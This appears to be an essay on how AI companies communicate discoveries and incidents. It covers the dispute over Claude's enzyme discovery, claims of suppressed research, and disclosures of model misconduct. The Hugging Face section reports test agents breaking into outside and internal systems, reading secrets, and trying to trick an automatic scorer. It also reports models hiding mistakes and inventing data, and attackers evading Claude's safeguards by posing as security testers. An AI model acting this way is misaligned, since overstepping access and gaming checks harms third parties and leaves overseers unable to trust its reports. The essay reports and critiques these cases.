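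AI has since done what Weil said it had. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, many more than the ten Erdős problems he had claimed. Weil's 2025 post was still false when he wrote it, and anyone who cited the episode as proof that AI could not do original mathematics has also turned out to be wrong.

### Claude and the enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology research group with its own laboratory, and a first result. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

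Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents, or copies of the model working on their own, spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They started with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. From these they picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 for people to read. One of these 20 systems, from viruses that infect bacteria, combined a known enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

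The repeats look somewhat like those in CRISPR. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that an infecting virus copied the repeats into short RNA molecules, which suggests that the repeats have a function. Nobody knows what that function is or has shown that the system can edit genes. Amodei nevertheless called the finding a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that could become a new way to edit genes, though he wrote that any practical use was unclear.

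Anthropic handled this uncertainty well. The one-line summary of its announcement described "an enzyme system whose function is still unknown", and several reporters also stated this prominently. Constantin (2026) put it in the headline, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, and Bassi (2026) put it directly under the headline of *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, in Smithsonian magazine. This agrees with the Cardiff group's finding that limits are more likely to be kept when they are part of the main claim than when they are in a separate caveat.

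Bassi told readers that the work was a major advance because Claude had made the discovery "mostly on its own". SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, linked to an early news story whose headline suggests even more independence: *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026).

Within days, The New York Times reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, in a story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published none of this, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre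 worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The company said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team could not see them. The announcement had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme itself, and Amodei mentioned that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways.

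Mestre had moved to a different explanation by October 8, when CNN published *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own, but he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that people's knowledge and direction had shaped the search more than the word "autonomous" implied. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

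Mestre and Anthropic could both be right about who came first, because Anthropic was talking about published work and Mestre about unpublished work. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, so Anthropic could fairly call the system new to the literature. The idea that nobody had noticed it is harder to defend. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems." Anthropic's denial about the training data is specific, and Mestre has offered no evidence against it, but outsiders cannot inspect the data. Two groups searching public DNA databases for unusual versions of the same enzymes could also find the same pattern independently.

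The charge about human direction is easier to examine because Anthropic's own documents differ. In the announcement, the scientists' involvement was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, as Bot Mutiny points out, divides the work into two phases. The agents ran the search "without human intervention", but in the later analysis "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." The announcement therefore left out a stage that people directed, which an editor comparing the two texts line by line should have caught. Bot Mutiny also lists differences in the figures, such as 950 agents in one document and 949 in the other, but these are ordinary rounding.

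A more accurate sentence would have been: "Claude agents picked out the pattern without human help, and our scientists then directed the analysis and tested it in the laboratory." That claim is still impressive. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought there had been a real shift, and said that an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgment about what mattered. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin was less impressed, saying such systems were good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and noting that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

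Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". One argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The dispute is partly about how to use the word. In its announcement, Anthropic compared the finding to CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as a strange repeat, years before anyone understood it. But most unexplained patterns do not turn out to be as important as CRISPR, so the comparison encourages readers to expect a result the evidence does not yet support.

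Anthropic updated its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), on October 7 but left in the claim of "only high-level direction." Mestre, who had used Claude for the kind of research Anthropic wanted to promote, said he would stop using it. Anthropic might have learned of the Copenhagen work by consulting a few specialists before publication, but that would also have risked revealing its result to competitors.

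Press coverage then exaggerated Mestre's objection too. The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) described him as suspicious and included Anthropic's denial. The newspaper Sabah's headline on October 16, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), referred to an alleged "stolen scientific discovery", eight days after CNN had reported that he was not alleging deliberate copying.

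## Reported episodes: findings and events unwelcome to the employer

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported this in December, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarized the story.

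An accusation that a company withheld research is harder to check than an exaggerated post. Anyone could compare Kevin Weil's claim about the Erdős problems with what GPT-5 had done, but outsiders can't read an unreleased study. They have to rely on internal documents and on what employees tell reporters, often anonymously.

### OpenAI's economic research

The best evidence in WIRED's story was a Slack message by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, which the reporters saw. They heard about Cunningham's message from sources. Anonymous sources suggested that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

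Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it is "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution. If OpenAI's economists found that AI was putting bookkeepers out of work, the company could follow this principle by publishing the result with a plan to retrain the bookkeepers. Kwon's message would also allow it to withhold the result until it had a plan.

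OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. This doesn't fully answer Cunningham's complaint, which was about the purpose of the research rather than the amount, since a larger team can also do more advocacy.

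eWeek made the charge sound stronger than its evidence. The headline has Cunningham accusing OpenAI of "silencing research", while the words quoted from his message describe a tension. The article also attributes at least two departures to censorship, but gives no reason for the second.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had complained under his own name. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict some publications, and had helped write OpenAI's rules on this, but the restrictions had become too much for him. His account is more useful than an anonymous one because readers can consider his position and ask him about it.

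OpenAI has since published a good deal about AI and work. *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, published in April 2026, sorted 921 occupations, with about 148 million US jobs, into four groups. About 18% of the jobs, or about 27 million, faced relatively high automation risk, 24% were likely to reorganize, 12% could grow, and 46% would see less immediate change.

The study is hard to reconcile with a ban on unwelcome subjects. OpenAI named occupations at risk, including telemarketers and proofreaders, and reported that people in the most exposed occupations used ChatGPT about three times as much as the workforce generally. It said unemployment had not risen most in those occupations, but warned that this did not prove AI was having no effect. In the full report, *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*, Chatterji wrote that "we cannot be complacent" and that broader disruption was still possible.

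The press coverage was more reassuring. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* said that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk of elimination in the near term, and that "among those", reorganization or expansion was more likely than outright losses. OpenAI's summary put the jobs likely to reorganize or grow in separate groups from the 18%. OpenAI had also written that its categories did not predict how many jobs would disappear.

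Later publications mostly concerned new kinds of work. In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) examined people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and suggested that their jobs could broaden. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance services, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Neither summary opens with people who lost work. OpenAI filed the April and September posts under "Global Affairs" on its website rather than "Research". This fits Cunningham's description, but the label is weak evidence of who controlled the findings.

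Suppose a company runs ten studies, five of which find job losses, and releases only the other five. Each paper could be accurate, but someone who read all five would wrongly think the company had found no job losses. Only a list of the studies the company started would show that five were missing.

Outside research could also help. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to propose projects that would use its tools and data to produce "credible, independent evidence". The projects have "review processes", but OpenAI does not explain in the announcement whether it can use these to stop a paper. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Economists can download the data and compare them with employment figures without joining a project, which makes an awkward finding harder to block, though OpenAI still decides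 which data to release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not see a significant effect on the US labour market. The headline overstates the disagreement, since Amodei was warning about the future and McCrory was describing the present. Still, Anthropic let an employee publish something in tension with its best-known message. That may have been an easy decision, as customers and politicians would rather hear that AI isn't destroying jobs.

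Tom Cunningham now works at METR on ways to measure AI's abilities. His staff profile there mentions his research on how people use ChatGPT but not why he left OpenAI.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven unnamed current and former research scientists told the newspaper about a tougher review process, and one described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than others.

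A company that keeps a new training method secret to protect its investment leaves readers uninformed, but one that publishes favourable comparisons with rivals and holds back unfavourable ones misleads readers into thinking its models are better than they are. The newspaper's sources described both, but the evidence for a general delay in publishing was stronger than the evidence about any particular paper.

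One source also said Google DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Both sources were anonymous, so readers had little reason to believe one over the other.

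Google DeepMind acknowledged changing its policies, but said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish and that it remained committed to advancing research. It published hundreds of papers a year, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a laboratory could publish that many on biology and robotics while holding back a few awkward ones about Gemini.

Google was more open with outsiders in 2026, when it let METR report on its internal models without first approving the text. This doesn't show how Google now treats papers by its own staff, who need its permission to publish and may want a promotion.

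### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in first, but it did not know who was responsible until OpenAI identified its own models. OpenAI had no chief communications officer at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Publisher | New information |
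|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| Late July | Hugging Face | A 23-page account of the attack |
| July 28 | OpenAI | Seven bullet points, including access to four accounts on other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI | A 37-page report, including warnings that staff had missed |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved |
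| September 16 | OpenAI | Six other cases of misconduct by its models, and rules for reporting them |

OpenAI (2026) titled its first post *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which sounds more like the announcement of a joint project than an admission. But OpenAI identified its own models as the cause in the first paragraph. It also called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary.

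The July post's statement that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" was also true but easy to misread. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's August report showed that the discovery came several days after the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on July 19, and staff found evidence against OpenAI's agents the next day. The July post acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity when the two companies connected, but it gave none of these dates.

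Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, counted the ten days from the weekend of the attack. If OpenAI's dates are right, it didn't know it had anything to disclose for most of that time, and it went public about a day after finding the evidence. That is a good defence against a charge of concealment, but it does little to answer a charge of negligence.

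The first post also promoted OpenAI's work. The company described the attack as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", argued that such models could help defenders, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that argument, along with praise from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, for OpenAI's cooperation. The post was an odd place to invite people to try the product, though the argument may well be right and defenders did need to know what the models could do.

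Several well-known people in AI soon asked OpenAI for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the research centre CSET, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the competitor Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions by saying that the investigation was still under way. The company promised a technical report but gave no date.

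Forlini (2026) compared the two companies' next publications in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report and named a piece of exploited software that the report did not identify. But Hugging Face gave exact dates for the attack, while OpenAI had still not disclosed when it learned that its models were responsible.

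OpenAI wrote in its bullet points that "no models planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Forlini took this to mean that none of the models was intended for the public, but one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had come out that month. OpenAI's wording was accurate because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and the other model, which the first post had called "pre-release", turned out to be a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

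The August report contained worse news for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that on-call staff had decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. In July OpenAI had told readers that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". The agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI had not mentioned the break-in or the secrets in its July post or the updates to it.

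OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstated this admission. OpenAI didn't write that a better response might have prevented the attack, though that is a fair inference, since the June alert came before the attack.

Critics still found gaps in OpenAI's report. Forlini noted that OpenAI had omitted the instructions its researchers gave the agents and had not answered her question about them. The report also left out examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the report contained almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning.

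OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge because its account omits its employees' reasoning. Readers know that someone decided on June 27 to let the test continue, but not what that person knew or feared. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for the omission. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A lawyer would probably advise any company in that position to write less about who decided what.

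OpenAI gave outsiders some of the material it left out of its own report. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent a total of six days at its offices. Greenblatt had publicly posted a 13-point list of questions about the incident in July, so OpenAI had picked someone unlikely to be lenient. The team received about 1,300 agent transcripts. According to the copy of their findings in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

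METR and Redwood also corrected the usual account of the agents' motive. They found that the agents could already produce answers, and that most had wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to get the answers to a test, and many reporters repeated this. It had labelled its early findings preliminary, but had also written that "all evidence" pointed to a narrow focus on solving the test. A communicator could have reported what the models took and left the reason open until someone had read the transcripts.

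However, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. Their work is strong evidence about what the agents did but does little to confirm what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack or in the week after it, and the dates for that still come from OpenAI.

On September 16 OpenAI described six more cases from the previous six months. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that they involved models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out which cases the company would report and what each report would include. Fried and Sabin (2026) added in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a process for employees to report safety problems internally. The published rules give outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to, but the framework is voluntary,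 and OpenAI judges which cases qualify.

OpenAI also changed its general description of the break-in. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the event mainly as a security issue and now thought that models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The new description is less comfortable for OpenAI because a company can repair a security flaw, but a model may keep a tendency to cheat wherever it runs.

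Delangue, who had praised OpenAI's cooperation in July, wanted the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. European rules already require developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web pointed out that this applies only to models on the market. The research prototype that led the attack was never on sale.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's admission may have encouraged them, or made theirs less embarrassing. Either way, the public learned about more incidents, which is one reason to reward the first company to admit one.

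### Anthropic's report on a cyberattack

Anthropic had faced nearly the opposite criticism in November 2025, when some people accused it of disclosing a problem to promote itself. It had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions.

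Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help companies, governments and researchers improve their defences. The report was embarrassing, since the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing, but it also flatteringly portrayed Claude as able to do most of a spy agency's hacking. Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. OpenAI made a similar argument about its own models the following July.

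The announcement contained a serious error. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected speed could be hundreds of times lower, which is still fast for a person typing commands but ordinary for a computer program. Anthropic listed the correction on the page, so later readers could see the change. Hugging Face was less open in July 2026, when it updated its account of the break-in to make clear that another company, Modal Labs, had not been hacked. Forlini described that update as quiet.

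Some security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, doubted the report because Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems. This was a strong objection because the report was meant to help defenders. Anthropic may have shared these details privately with the victims and the authorities, but other organizations could not use them or check the report against them.

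Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulators would restrict open-source models. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released many open models. We can't tell from either company's interest whether the attack happened as Anthropic described it.

Anthropic included facts that a pure advertisement would have left out. It reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, so the attackers had to check its work. The Hugging Face break-in has since made a largely automated attack much more plausible, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90%, which outsiders still can't check without the records.

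### A resignation at Anthropic

On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions. He described constant pressure at Anthropic to set aside what mattered most.

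The letter drew wide attention. It is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because Sharma gave his name and had worked on the subject. But he did not describe a particular decision, a suppressed finding or a false statement, so a reader can't tell whether, for example, Anthropic had released a model too early or Sharma was describing the ordinary strain of working at a fast-growing company. His duty of confidentiality may have prevented him from being more specific.

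Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its safeguards as a whole. This corrected some of the coverage, which had overstated his role, but did not address what he had written about pressure. The lack of detail in his charge might have made it hard to answer, but the company could have explained how employees can object to a launch they think conflicts with its values.

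### OpenAI's talk show

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, a live technology talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. Fidji Simo, the executive who told staff about the purchase, wrote that the "standard communications playbook" did not suit a company like OpenAI. She promised that TBPN would choose its guests, run its programming and make its own editorial decisions. She wrote that the purchase agreement protected this independence because the show's credibility depended on it.

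In the same message, Simo looked forward to using the team's "comms and marketing instincts" for OpenAI outside the show. The people who decide how to cover OpenAI on air may also help to promote it. The show joined OpenAI's strategy department and reports to Chris Lehane, who by November was also leading the communications team, whereas a newspaper that wanted an independent newsroom would not normally have its editor report to the head of public relations.

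Jordi Hays, one of the hosts, said that TBPN had sometimes criticized the industry but that OpenAI's openness to feedback had impressed him. He described the sale as a move from commentary to "real impact" in how people use and understand AI. That ambition is reasonable for someone joining a communications team, but it is less reassuring to viewers who want a host to ask OpenAI's executives hard questions.

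There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI has kept its promise. The announcement does not quote the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if Lehane objected to a guest, or whether the hosts could keep the show's name if they left. The announcement also does not mention an independent editor or board to hear complaints.

Viewers could test the promise, since TBPN posts on YouTube. They could count how often critics of OpenAI appeared before and after April, and compare how the show treated the Hugging Face break-in with how it treated the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. A clear drop in criticism would be a bad sign, but it would not prove that Lehane had interfered, because hosts may go easier on the company that pays them without being asked, and some critics may refuse to appear on a show that OpenAI owns.
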